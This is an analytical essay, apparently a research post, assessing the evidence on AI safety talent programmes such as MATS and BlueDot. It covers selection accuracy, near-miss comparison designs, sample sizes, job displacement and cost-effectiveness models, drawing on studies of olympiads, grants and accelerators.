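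The scores rose by 0.05 on average, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most scores lay between 5 and 8. A talent search based on these meetings would probably have missed the two people who now seemed strongest, because they had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

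The published figures don't include a correlation, but they allow a rough estimate. If both sets of scores had the same standard deviation s, the correlation between them was 1 − 1.37²/(2s²). That gives 0.06 if s was 1 and 0.58 if s was 1.5. Both values of s are plausible for scores mostly between 5 and 8, so these meetings could have been nearly uninformative or about as informative as a MATS application.

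The true correlation was probably lower than the one in the data, because the researcher didn't write down any scores at the time and guessed them later, knowing how people had turned out. Hindsight tends to pull such guesses towards the known outcome. The researcher took the exercise "not too seriously", essentially for this reason, but still concluded that they were pretty bad at identifying great people from a single early meeting.

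The results for people with the highest first scores also count against narrow searches. Most of them stayed at the same level or slipped a little, as regression to the mean would predict. The researcher thought those who stayed at that level were more likely than not to get a job at a safety organisation, but were probably not top-tier researchers. The meetings seem to have been reasonably good at finding competent people but poor at finding exceptional ones, which is similar to one observer's impression of selection at MATS.

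### Rejections of people who later succeeded

Chan's own career shows what selectors can miss. Chan avoided science and mathematics at school, didn't take part in olympiads and couldn't program when they arrived at university. In 2015 the organiser of a Center for Applied Rationality workshop told Chan that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI turned Chan down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. By early 2023 Chan had worked at Redwood Research, joined the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and helped write at least five papers in a year.

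Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had a similar run of bad signs. A research internship went so badly that Barnes concluded technical work was a poor fit. No large technology company interviewed Barnes for an internship. One AI company declined to extend a temporary role and instead offered Barnes a very junior job as an operations assistant. Managers at an AI company also discussed firing Barnes because nobody was excited about the work.

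Barnes also probably fell short of the usual standard on the coding test for Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp, but attended anyway. Barnes worked in pairs there and found that supposedly excellent programmers weren't much faster. A short trial can therefore correct people's views of their own ability, as well as an organiser's view of it. This matters because rejection can lead people to give up on AI safety, as it did for a few people Chan had met who were turned down by MATS and a Redwood programme. A mistaken rejection may stop someone from applying elsewhere, in which case the selectors won't find out that they were wrong.

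These stories prove that selectors sometimes miss excellent people but, like the career stories of influential researchers, they can't show how often. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to track everyone a programme rejected.

Barnes later had to make hiring decisions and felt very uncertain about most of them, even after extended work trials. How quickly someone will improve matters more than what they can already do, but a trial mostly shows the latter. Some candidates whom Barnes turned down had much better technical skills than Barnes had at the same age. Performance in a trial also depended on circumstances such as whether the candidate worked from the office and how much attention Barnes had given them. This is a concern for broad programmes too, since SPAR's mentors face the same difficulties when they watch a participant for three months.

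### Olympiad medallists several decades later

Nobody has followed AI safety applicants for long enough to know who became influential, but economists have done this for mathematicians. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. It included people regardless of their later success, so it avoids the main weakness of career stories.

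Scores at the olympiad predicted careers well. Participants averaged 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. It was also associated with a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. An 11-point difference therefore corresponded to a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of winning, which is large given that only 0.2% of participants won the medal. Points on the hardest problems predicted careers best.

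These differences appeared among teenagers who were already among the best in their countries. Range restriction evidently doesn't hide all differences in later performance when the test is hard enough to separate the very good from the exceptional and the sample includes thousands of people. However, a good score didn't guarantee a career in research. Participants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. A funder who identifies talent but doesn't support it may lose much of the benefit.

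The follow-up study is more useful for choosing between a search and a broad programme. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) compared medallists in five science olympiads with the winners of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematics olympiad won a major prize, compared with one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful of ten leading universities. But former olympiad competitors won only 107 of the 2,124 prizes awarded, or 5%, and their share was only about 13% even in mathematics.

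A funder who backed only olympiad medallists would therefore have had far better odds on each person but missed about 95% of the prizewinners. That figure somewhat overstates what olympiads miss, since many of the winners went to school when few countries took part. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. Agarwal and Gaule are both affiliated with the Global Talent Fund, so they have a stake in the subject.

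Olympiad results in other subjects predicted prizes much less well. Agarwal and colleagues found no prizes among biology medallists and only one among chemistry medallists, so a test can identify very able students without predicting who will lead a field. AI safety includes mathematical theory, large experiments and policy work, so it's unclear which olympiad it most resembles. This evidence gives SPARC's organisers some support for considering mathematics results, and more for also admitting writers and original thinkers, as Yan Zhang tried.

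### Young stars and adult stars

A recent review of other fields seems to point the opposite way. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined data on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music and chess, and found that the best young performers and the best adults were nearly 90% different people. For example, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of international adult athletes had not competed internationally as juniors.

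Those figures are compatible with early performance strongly predicting later performance. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that only 13% of the eventual top 1% came from the top 1% of early performers, and that 93% of the people in the two groups combined belonged to only one of them. At a correlation of 0.7, that second figure would still be 84%. And if 28% of international adult athletes had already competed internationally as juniors, selectors could have found that 28% by choosing from a small group of teenagers.

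Güllich and colleagues also report that, among the very best adults, those who had performed better when young reached slightly lower peaks. They suggest that early specialisation may partly explain this. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog Punditokraterne's post *Selektions bias* (2025), replies that selection alone can produce this pattern. Someone who reached the top after a slow start must have had other strengths, so studying only people at the top can make a good start look like a handicap. The same distortion could explain MATS's results for the coding test. Early specialisation may still be harmful, but this correlation alone isn't a good reason for funders to avoid prodigies.

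### The future Nobel laureates whom Terman passed over

The best-known failure of early selection comes from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in the 1920s. He looked for children with very high IQs and followed 1,528 of them through life. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two children he had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

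Critics have used this to argue that IQ tests can't identify genius. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from a pool of 168,000 children and concluded that he was always unlikely to pick a future laureate, because Nobel Prizes are extremely rare and his IQ threshold was very high. The changes that would have let him select one or both men weren't practical.

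Terman selected about 0.9% of the pool, and the two future laureates made up one in 84,000 of it. In a simpler calculation using these figures, if IQ at school and later achievement had a correlation of 0.5, each laureate would have had a 43% chance of selection, and Terman would have missed both about a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, he would have missed both about three quarters of the time. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence about IQ tests, but they illustrate how a narrow search can use an informative test and still miss the highest achievers. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring several traits, including some that aren't cognitive.

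Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who have studied mathematically gifted children for decades, argue that differences in ability predict achievement even within the top 1%. They say that to detect this, a study needs a test hard enough to separate its best takers, a large sample, measures of several kinds of rare achievement, and enough time for people to achieve them.

MATS's analyses of performance meet few of these conditions, because each programme has fewer than 100 fellows and the ratings were made after a few months. Its applicant records would come much closer to meeting them if someone followed all 2,203 applicants from summer 2026, including those MATS rejected, for ten years.

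## What comparison groups have shown and why AI safety lacks them

Following rejected applicants would also help show how much a programme adds. If people who narrowly miss a place at MATS do almost as well as those who narrowly get one, most of the fellows' success comes from how they were selected. AI safety programmes turn away thousands of applicants a year, but none is known to have published what those applicants went on to do.

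### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters looked for this kind of evidence in what 17 programmes had published. She used AI to search the material, then checked every figure against the live web pages. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

| Practice | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants | 0 |
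| Chose its measures of success before a round began | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

The programmes that mentioned what participants would have done without them all relied on participants' own opinions. MATS warns that its alumni's answers are subjective and "not a controlled estimate". LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters suspects that most of the 30% of MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend would have entered the field anyway.

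The richest organisations tended to publish the least detail. BlueDot has raised $35 million but doesn't explain its 25% figure, while AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, paid for an outside evaluation. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably commissioned the evaluation because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded organisations had little reason to do the same. This explanation is plausible, and it places much of the responsibility on funders, who could require grantees to include a comparison group.

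No AI safety programme appears to have published results for a comparison group since the audit. The newest analysis of several fellowships, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), sorts the projects they offer by research topic and doesn't follow the participants.

### How a near-miss study works

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above and just below an admission cutoff. It needs a numerical application score, a cutoff, and an outcome that researchers can look up for everyone.

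Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets 70 or more. Eighteen months after the decisions, researchers use LinkedIn and staff pages to find out who works full time on AI safety. They plot this outcome against the score, then fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones. Say the first line rises from 40% to 50% as scores go from 50 to just below 70, and the second rises from 70% to 80% as scores go from 70 to 90. The share working full time on AI safety jumps from 50% to 70% at the cutoff, so the estimated effect of admission is 20 percentage points.

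If scores were spread evenly from 50 to 90, comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would give 75% against 45%, a gap of 30 points instead of 20.

The design works because early ratings are too noisy for assessors to reliably tell a 69 from a 71, so which side of the cutoff someone lands on is largely luck. It fails if staff move their favourites above the cutoff. A commenter who works with ML4Good objected that some cutoffs aren't arbitrary, because a programme may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, whether that is 15 people or 25. This barely weakens the design, which only requires the last person admitted and the first person rejected to be similar, as the commenter expected they would be.

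It is hard to study MATS by comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Until summer 2026, each research group judged its own applicants, so earlier programmes have no common score. In summer 2026, the common score mattered mainly for choosing finalists, and only about 16% of finalists (126 of 804) received offers. If a place at MATS raised a person's chance of a career in AI safety by 20 percentage points, applicants just above the finalist cutoff would be only about 3 points more likely to have such a career than those just below it, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect.

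A better comparison group would be the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who received no offer. MATS could compare them with the lowest-ranked fellows on the same mentors' lists. So far, MATS has checked only whether mentors ranked the applicants near the cutoff, not what those applicants did afterwards.

Even a well-run near-miss study would need careful interpretation. Some people who miss out on MATS attend another fellowship, so the difference in outcomes between applicants who were narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected would show only what MATS adds over the next best option. Rejection can also discourage people. A commenter on a study of effective altruism conferences pointed out that being turned down for an event feels very different from there being no event at all. If rejection pushes people out of the field, the difference will overstate the benefit of MATS, because it will include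 harm that the programme itself caused.

Applicants gave their information for admission decisions, so Thomas-Walters says organisers need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification before using it for research. She also recommends publishing the definitions and planned analysis beforehand, to prevent programmes from running the analysis privately and publishing it only if the result is flattering. Ideally, someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted would classify their careers.

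### How many people a study needs

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who succeed. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at 80%. Telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one requires 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 people per group.

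A regression discontinuity study needs more people because it estimates the outcome at the edge of each group instead of the group's average. If scores are evenly spread and straight lines fit well, it needs four times as many.

| Difference to detect | Simple comparison, per group | Regression discontinuity, per side |
|---|---|---|
| 70% against 40% | 40 | 160 |
| 70% against 50% | 90 | 360 |
| 70% against 60% | 350 | 1,400 |

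ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16. With 30 people in each group, even a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 percentage points or more, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence about whether ARENA works. MATS could collect data on 90 narrowly rejected applicants from two programmes and 360 fellows from three. Most other programmes would have to pool their data.

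Researchers could pool the programmes by measuring each applicant's distance from the relevant cutoff, but the resulting average might hide the difference between an excellent programme and a useless one. Many people also apply to several programmes, so the same person could count as a near miss for one and a participant in another.

Money is not the main obstacle. Another commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to report what they are doing now. For 90 people, that would cost $4,500, a sixth of the stipend and computing budget for one MATS fellow in summer 2026.

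### Whether someone else would have filled the job

A near-miss study can show that a programme helped people get jobs, but not that the field gained from it. Suppose a fellowship gets 20 extra people into safety jobs, and employers would otherwise have filled 15 of those jobs with equally good people. The field then gains five people's work, plus whatever the 15 displaced candidates do for AI safety elsewhere.

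None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. That doesn't show that the employer's next choice would have been worse.

Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of a hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had never applied. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help.

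Animal advocacy groups have tried to allow for the problem. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), which helps people find jobs in that field, counts its results in units roughly equal in value to a top candidate appearing "out of nowhere" and taking an average role. That candidate would displace someone else, so the unit appears to count only the improvement over the person displaced. The organisation estimated that its online course had produced five such units. It based later estimates on interviews with people who had found jobs. These estimates still depend on participants' opinions, but the staff were trying to estimate the right quantity.

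Displacement probably matters most for junior research jobs, because placing one more junior applicant adds little if there are already plenty. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes in 2026, which is a lot for a field that BlueDot estimates at a few thousand people.

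Displacement matters less for founders, because someone who starts an organisation such as Apollo Research creates jobs instead of taking one. This favours programmes that can find founders, although a new organisation may still compete with others for money and staff.

Changing who gets a job can also be useful. Another commenter pointed out that a selective programme saves employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

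### MATS's reply to the audit

Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to speed up careers. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes a study easier, because researchers can measure how long each person takes to get a first job. She is right, but one check at 18 months wouldn't be enough. If 70% of fellows and 50% of near misses were in the field by then, the programme might have added 20 people for every 100 fellows, or only brought those 20 in sooner. If the near misses also reached 70% a year later, the programme only sped up the fellows' entry. A second check after three years would help distinguish the two.

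Kidd also argued that the best applicants would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, since a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a leading safety organisation. This suggests that MATS was the best option its fellows had at the time, but it is little evidence of where they would have been a year or two later without the programme.

Some of Kidd's objections were to a different proposal, from a commenter in global health, to choose fellows by lottery from among the strongest applicants for one round. Kidd replied that the mentors who choose the fellows are volunteers and want only the best people, and that each programme is too valuable to weaken when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. These are serious reasons not to hold a lottery, especially if the best mentors would leave. But they don't apply to looking up past applicants, which, as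 Thomas-Walters replied, wouldn't require anyone to take a fellow they didn't want.

Kidd points out that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading research roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear. This would delay a study of new applicants, but the people MATS rejected for its winter 2023–24 programme have already had well over 18 months. The lack of a common score is a bigger problem for studying them, though mentors may still have their old rankings.

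According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. They may be very good, and may explain why it keeps funding MATS, but outsiders can't tell whether they include rejected applicants, and other programmes can't learn from them. Kidd initially doubted that an independent analysis would be better, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge AI safety work, but later agreed that one by a capable team would be preferable. Evaluators do need that expertise to judge the importance of someone's research, but they mostly don't need it to find out whether rejected applicants have safety jobs.

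### What comparison groups have shown elsewhere

The closest parallel to a selective fellowship is probably a research grant for people who have just finished a doctorate. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked rejected applicants in a Dutch programme that ranked applicants and funded everyone above a cutoff.

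| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |
| Publications and citations | No jump at the line | No jump at the line |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000.

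Part of the gap came from losers giving up. If they had applied for mid-career grants as often as the winners did, with the success rates in the table, between a third and a half of the 16-point gap would have disappeared. Discouragement therefore matters a lot in near-miss studies, because the jump they measure combines it with the winners' advantage.

The last row of the table is a more serious warning for AI safety, because an early grant made people more likely to become professors without measurably increasing their research output or its influence. A fellowship could likewise greatly improve its fellows' job prospects without improving their research, and a study that counted only jobs could not show whether their research had improved.

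The Dutch result may also be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the analysis across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of all early losers. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit of winning was therefore a selection effect.

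Near-miss studies can also help show which part of a programme matters. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used 3,258 applications to Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space. From each round of about 100 companies, judges chose about 20 for extra support, including monthly half-hour meetings with advisers, introductions to prominent visitors and publicity.

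Cash and office space alone had no detectable effect on companies near the first line. Near the second line, companies that also got the extra support raised about three times as much capital and averaged 1.8 employees instead of 0.9. Only 59 companies received this support, and Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from advice and how much from the prestige of being chosen. Still, the result suggests that mentors and reputation might matter more to a fellowship's success than its stipend.

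Studies closer to AI safety have been smaller and less conclusive. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of an effective altruism conference in Australia before the event and again six months later, and compared their changes with those of people on the mailing list who didn't attend. They found no convincing difference on any of 20 measures, including friendships, attitudes and job applications. The only significant difference, in donations, seemed to come from the timing of a few large gifts.

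That contrasts sharply with attendees' usual enthusiasm, but Fodor and Tidmarsh's study had only 78 respondents, too few to settle much. A commenter on the study calculated that it had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its scales, and that a good test would need around 200 people per group. The groups also differed from the start, with attendees reporting 12.9 friends in the movement and the others 4.9. Comparing changes instead of levels helps only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

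Randomised trials avoid that problem, provided participants reply to the follow-up. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two trials, one of hour-long advice calls (134 applicants) and one of a nine-week online course (321 applicants). In each, staff offered the service to about half the applicants, chosen at random, and turned the rest away. Six months later, the people offered a service seemed to have made more progress on several measures.

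However, people who had been turned away were less likely to answer the later survey, which undid some of the benefit of randomising. Another organisation reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Checking LinkedIn profiles also gave promising results and didn't depend on survey replies, which supports Thomas-Walters's plan to use public records. Animal Advocacy Careers said it would not use a control group again for at least one of its services.

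The closest thing to a near-miss study of an AI safety talent search comes from Leaf, which runs programmes for exceptional teenagers in Britain on how to do good with their careers. In 2023 it received 755 applications for a residential programme. Three months later, it compared the applicants it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them.

Leaf's managing director called the results disappointing. They showed some signs of positive change, but not enough to seem worth the cost, so Leaf stopped prioritising residential programmes and moved to online courses, which cost about £250 for each student who completed one at the highest level. The full results aren't public and three months is very short, so this is only modest evidence against residential camps such as ESPR. The results do answer Kidd's question about what a programme would gain from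 a rigorous study, because they led Leaf to change its plans.

Leaf has since joined forces with Non-Trivial, a similar programme. Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026) reports on the careers of more than 500 alumni but doesn't compare them with those of rejected applicants. In 2026, Leaf's courses and Non-Trivial's main introductory programme together accepted about 1,450 students from more than 11,000 applications. The two organisations may have enough applicants for a regression discontinuity study without pooling data with others, though they would have to wait years to see what careers those applicants pursue.

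### The few participants who may matter most

The commenter from ML4Good thinks the best three people in a group of 15 matter most. They objected that a near-miss study would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so it would provide no evidence about the top three, whom any sensible programme would have admitted.

A near-miss study compares applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected, so it measures how much a programme helps people near the admission line. This is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand a fellowship from 60 places to 70, and a large jump in outcomes at the line would support a wider intake. If there were no jump, the case for a wider intake would be weak, but the programme might still greatly help its best few participants. That effect matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for a talent search.

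The same near-miss result can be compatible with very different estimates of a programme's total effect. Suppose one person in a group of 60 accounts for half of the group's eventual impact, and a near-miss study suggests that the programme caused 20% of everyone else's. If the top person would have done just as well without the programme, it caused 10% of the group's total impact. If the programme caused half of that person's impact, it caused 35% of the group's total.

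Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the biggest difference to those near the admission cutoff. This is plausible, and if true it would weaken the case for talent searches. Like the commenter's view, however, it is a guess about applicants her study wouldn't examine.

The commenter also said that nobody admitted from the bottom tenth of candidates had ever turned out to be in the top tenth. Even if the ratings were worthless, such a case would occur only about once in every seven groups of 15, so never having seen one is weak evidence that the ratings work, unless the commenter was thinking of dozens of groups.

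Researchers can study strong applicants without deliberately turning any away. *Identifying and Boosting "Gazelles"* (González-Uribe and Reyes, 2019) examined a Colombian business accelerator that randomly assigned three judges to each of its 135 applicants. Some judges were much stricter than others, so some strong applicants were rejected by chance and some weak ones were admitted. This let the researchers compare admitted and rejected applicants of similar promise, even far from the usual admission cutoff.

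Among applicants whose admission depended on which judges they happened to get, a place in the accelerator raised annual revenue by about $20,000, or 166%, compared with those rejected. The gains came from applicants with high potential, and weak applicants admitted by generous judges showed no apparent improvement. The accelerator offered training, advice and publicity but no cash, so it was somewhat closer to a mentored fellowship than Start-Up Chile was.

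This is the best evidence here that selective programmes can help strong people as well as pick them, and it counts against Thomas-Walters's guess. If AI safety works the same way, admitting many more weak applicants would add little, while finding strong applicants whom strict assessors rejected would add a lot. But 135 young businesses in one Colombian city are a small sample from a very different field, and revenue is much easier to measure than good research.

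An AI safety programme could copy the method if it assigns applications to reviewers more or less at random and keeps each reviewer's scores. Another possible comparison group is people who accept a place and then can't come. Tidmarsh suggested grouping such people from many conferences over several years. Fellowships could do the same, as long as they left out anyone who withdrew for a better offer.

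## Costs, mentors and the case for funding each strategy

Without comparison groups, nobody knows how much any of these programmes raises a participant's chance of becoming influential. A funder can still work out how large the increase would have to be for one programme to be better value than another.

### What each programme must achieve to break even

In a simple model, the value a programme produces per dollar is:

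(p₁ − p₀) × V / C

Here p₁ is a participant's chance of becoming an influential researcher with the programme, p₀ is the chance without it, V is the value of one influential researcher and C is the cost per participant.

MATS represents the narrow strategy, and Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for its 2026 programmes. BlueDot Impact, which represents the broad strategy, lists 3,500 people trained and $5 million raised in 2024, or about $1,430 per person if it spent what it raised.

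| | MATS | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $40,800 (published) | $1,430 (estimated from published figures) |
| Participants per $1 million | 25 | 700 |
| Added chance of becoming influential | 1 percentage point (assumed) | 0.035 percentage points (needed to break even) |
| Extra influential researchers per $1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A MATS place costs about 29 times as much as a BlueDot place, so to be equally good value for money, MATS has to add 29 times as much to each participant's chance of becoming an influential researcher. If MATS adds 1 percentage point, BlueDot matches its value for money by producing one extra influential researcher for about every 2,900 students. If MATS adds 5 points, BlueDot needs one for about every 570. This comparison doesn't depend on how valuable an influential researcher is, provided that those from the two programmes are equally valuable.

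The ratio of 29 is rough. Using BlueDot's 2022 cost of £440 per student would raise it to about 75. If the 3,500 is a running total rather than one year's intake, the ratio falls to about 21.

We can't tell from track records which programme is ahead. Of the 20 influential researchers examined earlier, only Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS, which had 446 alumni by late 2025. If he is the only one so far and MATS deserves all the credit, it has raised each fellow's chance of becoming influential by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and BlueDot would need one success per 12,700 students to match it. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000, so one influential researcher who owed their career to its courses would put it roughly level with MATS.

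BlueDot compares better with MATS if we count everyone who enters the field, not only future leaders. If BlueDot still redirects careers at the rate it estimated for 2022 (20 among 342 students), each redirected career costs about $24,000, within the $6,000 to $60,000 estimated for AI Safety Camp. Each MATS fellow costs $40,800, so MATS would cost more per added entrant even if none of its fellows would have entered the field without it. If MATS raises the chance of entry by 20 percentage points (an assumed figure), each added entrant costs $204,000 and would have to be worth more than eight times as much as one of BlueDot's for MATS to be as cost-effective. BlueDot's figure leaves out the fellowships and grants that many of its graduates later need, though, which others pay for.

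### How much better selection is worth

Advocates of talent searches would say that the extra cost is justified because searches select better people. The assumption most favourable to them is that only the eventual top 1% of performers matter. If early ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the top 5% by rating include 36% of those performers, as calculated earlier. A place in the search is then about seven times as likely to go to one of them as a place filled at random. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about four times as likely, and even with perfect prediction it would be only 20 times as likely.

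If MATS and BlueDot recruited from the same pool and helped each person equally, better selection could not justify paying 29 times as much per place, however heavy the tail. MATS's applicants are probably stronger to begin with, which makes its real advantage larger. But to justify a good part of its price, MATS probably has to do more for each fellow than a course could.

A cheap search passes this test much more easily. SPARC costs $3,300 to $5,000 per student, two to four times as much as a place on BlueDot, so even fairly weak predictions could justify the extra cost. SPARC's main disadvantage is that its students are years away from doing research.

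Poor prediction supports a broad intake for a different reason. When selectors predict poorly who will become influential, a talent search misses most of those people, and a funder who wants to reach them too has to pay for many more places.

### The 2023 cost-effectiveness models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate answers to these questions by modelling programmes for students and professionals, including some of its own. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). The models multiply each participant's expected research time by factors for job, ability, topic, productivity, delay and the chance of staying in AI, then subtract what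 the participant would have produced without the programme.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Research prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
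| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Salary and support for one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

In the table, the student group is about 30 times as cost-effective as Atlas, the only talent search among school students listed. But the Center assumed that Atlas participants who became researchers would be only about 10% more able than the average researcher, and that undergraduates from the student group would be about average, so selecting for talent adds almost nothing to the estimate. With everything else unchanged, Atlas participants would have to average about 33 times the ability of an ordinary researcher to match the student group. Someone who believes ability is heavy-tailed might accept that figure for one or two students in a hundred, but it is very hard to believe as an average.

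In the last row, the Center assumed excellent selection by giving the hypothetical scientist ten times average ability. The result was close to that of the student group.

Whether a funder should back students or professionals can also depend on how it values delayed research. The Center counted research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work in a growing field attracts others. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate, is worth about 17% of one done today. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because it needs more advanced AI systems to study, would value that future year at more than four times a present one.

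Judgements about which research topics are relevant matter even more. The Center acknowledged that two plausible views could change a programme's estimated benefit more than a thousandfold. It called its assumptions first-pass guesses and asked readers to treat its results as a starting point for discussion.

The figure for the NeurIPS social shows why. It works out to about half a year of extra research for each of the roughly 300 attendees, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter who went through the code reasonably found this surprising. The model assumes that attending slightly shifts what people work on for years afterwards. Many attendees were professors, and the model counts each professor as ten scientists.

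### Why the next grant can buy less than the last

Even if the social was as good as the model implies, spending $1 million on socials would not produce 29,000 research years. The money would pay for about 190 events of the same size, and the same people would soon be attending all of them. The Center thought that socials scaled much less well than workshops or prizes. A funder considering a new grant needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next dollar will achieve, rather than the average return on past spending.

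MATS's average cost per fellow is likely to be well above the $40,800 cost of an additional fellow, since MATS has to pay for much of its staff and systems however many fellows it takes. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totalling $20.9 million for 2025, up from $6.2 million for 2024. MATS was supporting about 200 fellows a year in 2025, so that year's gifts come to about $104,000 per fellow. The true average is probably lower, because some of the money may have been for 2026.

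Additional fellows may also be less promising than the earlier ones. Suppose that the first 100 places produce one influential researcher and further places produce one per 300 (both rates are invented). At an average of $104,000 per place, the first influential researcher costs $10.4 million. The next costs $12.2 million, even though each new place is much cheaper.

Past successes can also reflect how empty the field once was. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $143,000 grant that four of its grantmakers made in August 2023 to start Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A similar team funded today would enter a field with far more organisations and money. Judging the programme's value also requires counting the cost of the misses, although Manifund argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value" because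 giving depends on a few hits. The $160 million shows that another funder was impressed, but it doesn't show that the research was useful.

This case also supports backing a few people early, but the four people who chose them knew the field very well. Two of the four were Ryan Kidd and Evan Hubinger, who was the first MATS mentor. Timaeus is also one of MATS's successes.

Asya Bergal's view of the best use of money has also changed. In 2021, Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy on both technical research grants and grants for bringing people into the field, and came to think that the team bringing people in was several times as useful as the technical team, perhaps ten times. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal still calls this work badly underrated, but says that opportunities for technical grants have improved significantly since 2021.

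### Mentors limit both strategies

The cost model leaves out mentors' time, which money can't quickly buy. A typical MATS programme now has about 120 fellows and 100 unpaid mentors. If each fellow takes two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, and an hour of the mentor's research is worth $500, mentoring adds $12,000, or nearly 30%, to the cost of a place. The two hours and the $500 are assumptions, and $500 could be far too low for the best researchers.

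Kidd wrote in a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders and found support for this. According to MATS, organisations had money to hire junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, so they took only those who needed little help. This evidence summarises impressions from interviews. MATS also has an interest in the question because it trains many of the people these employers might hire, but the finding is unfavourable to a programme that mainly produces junior researchers.

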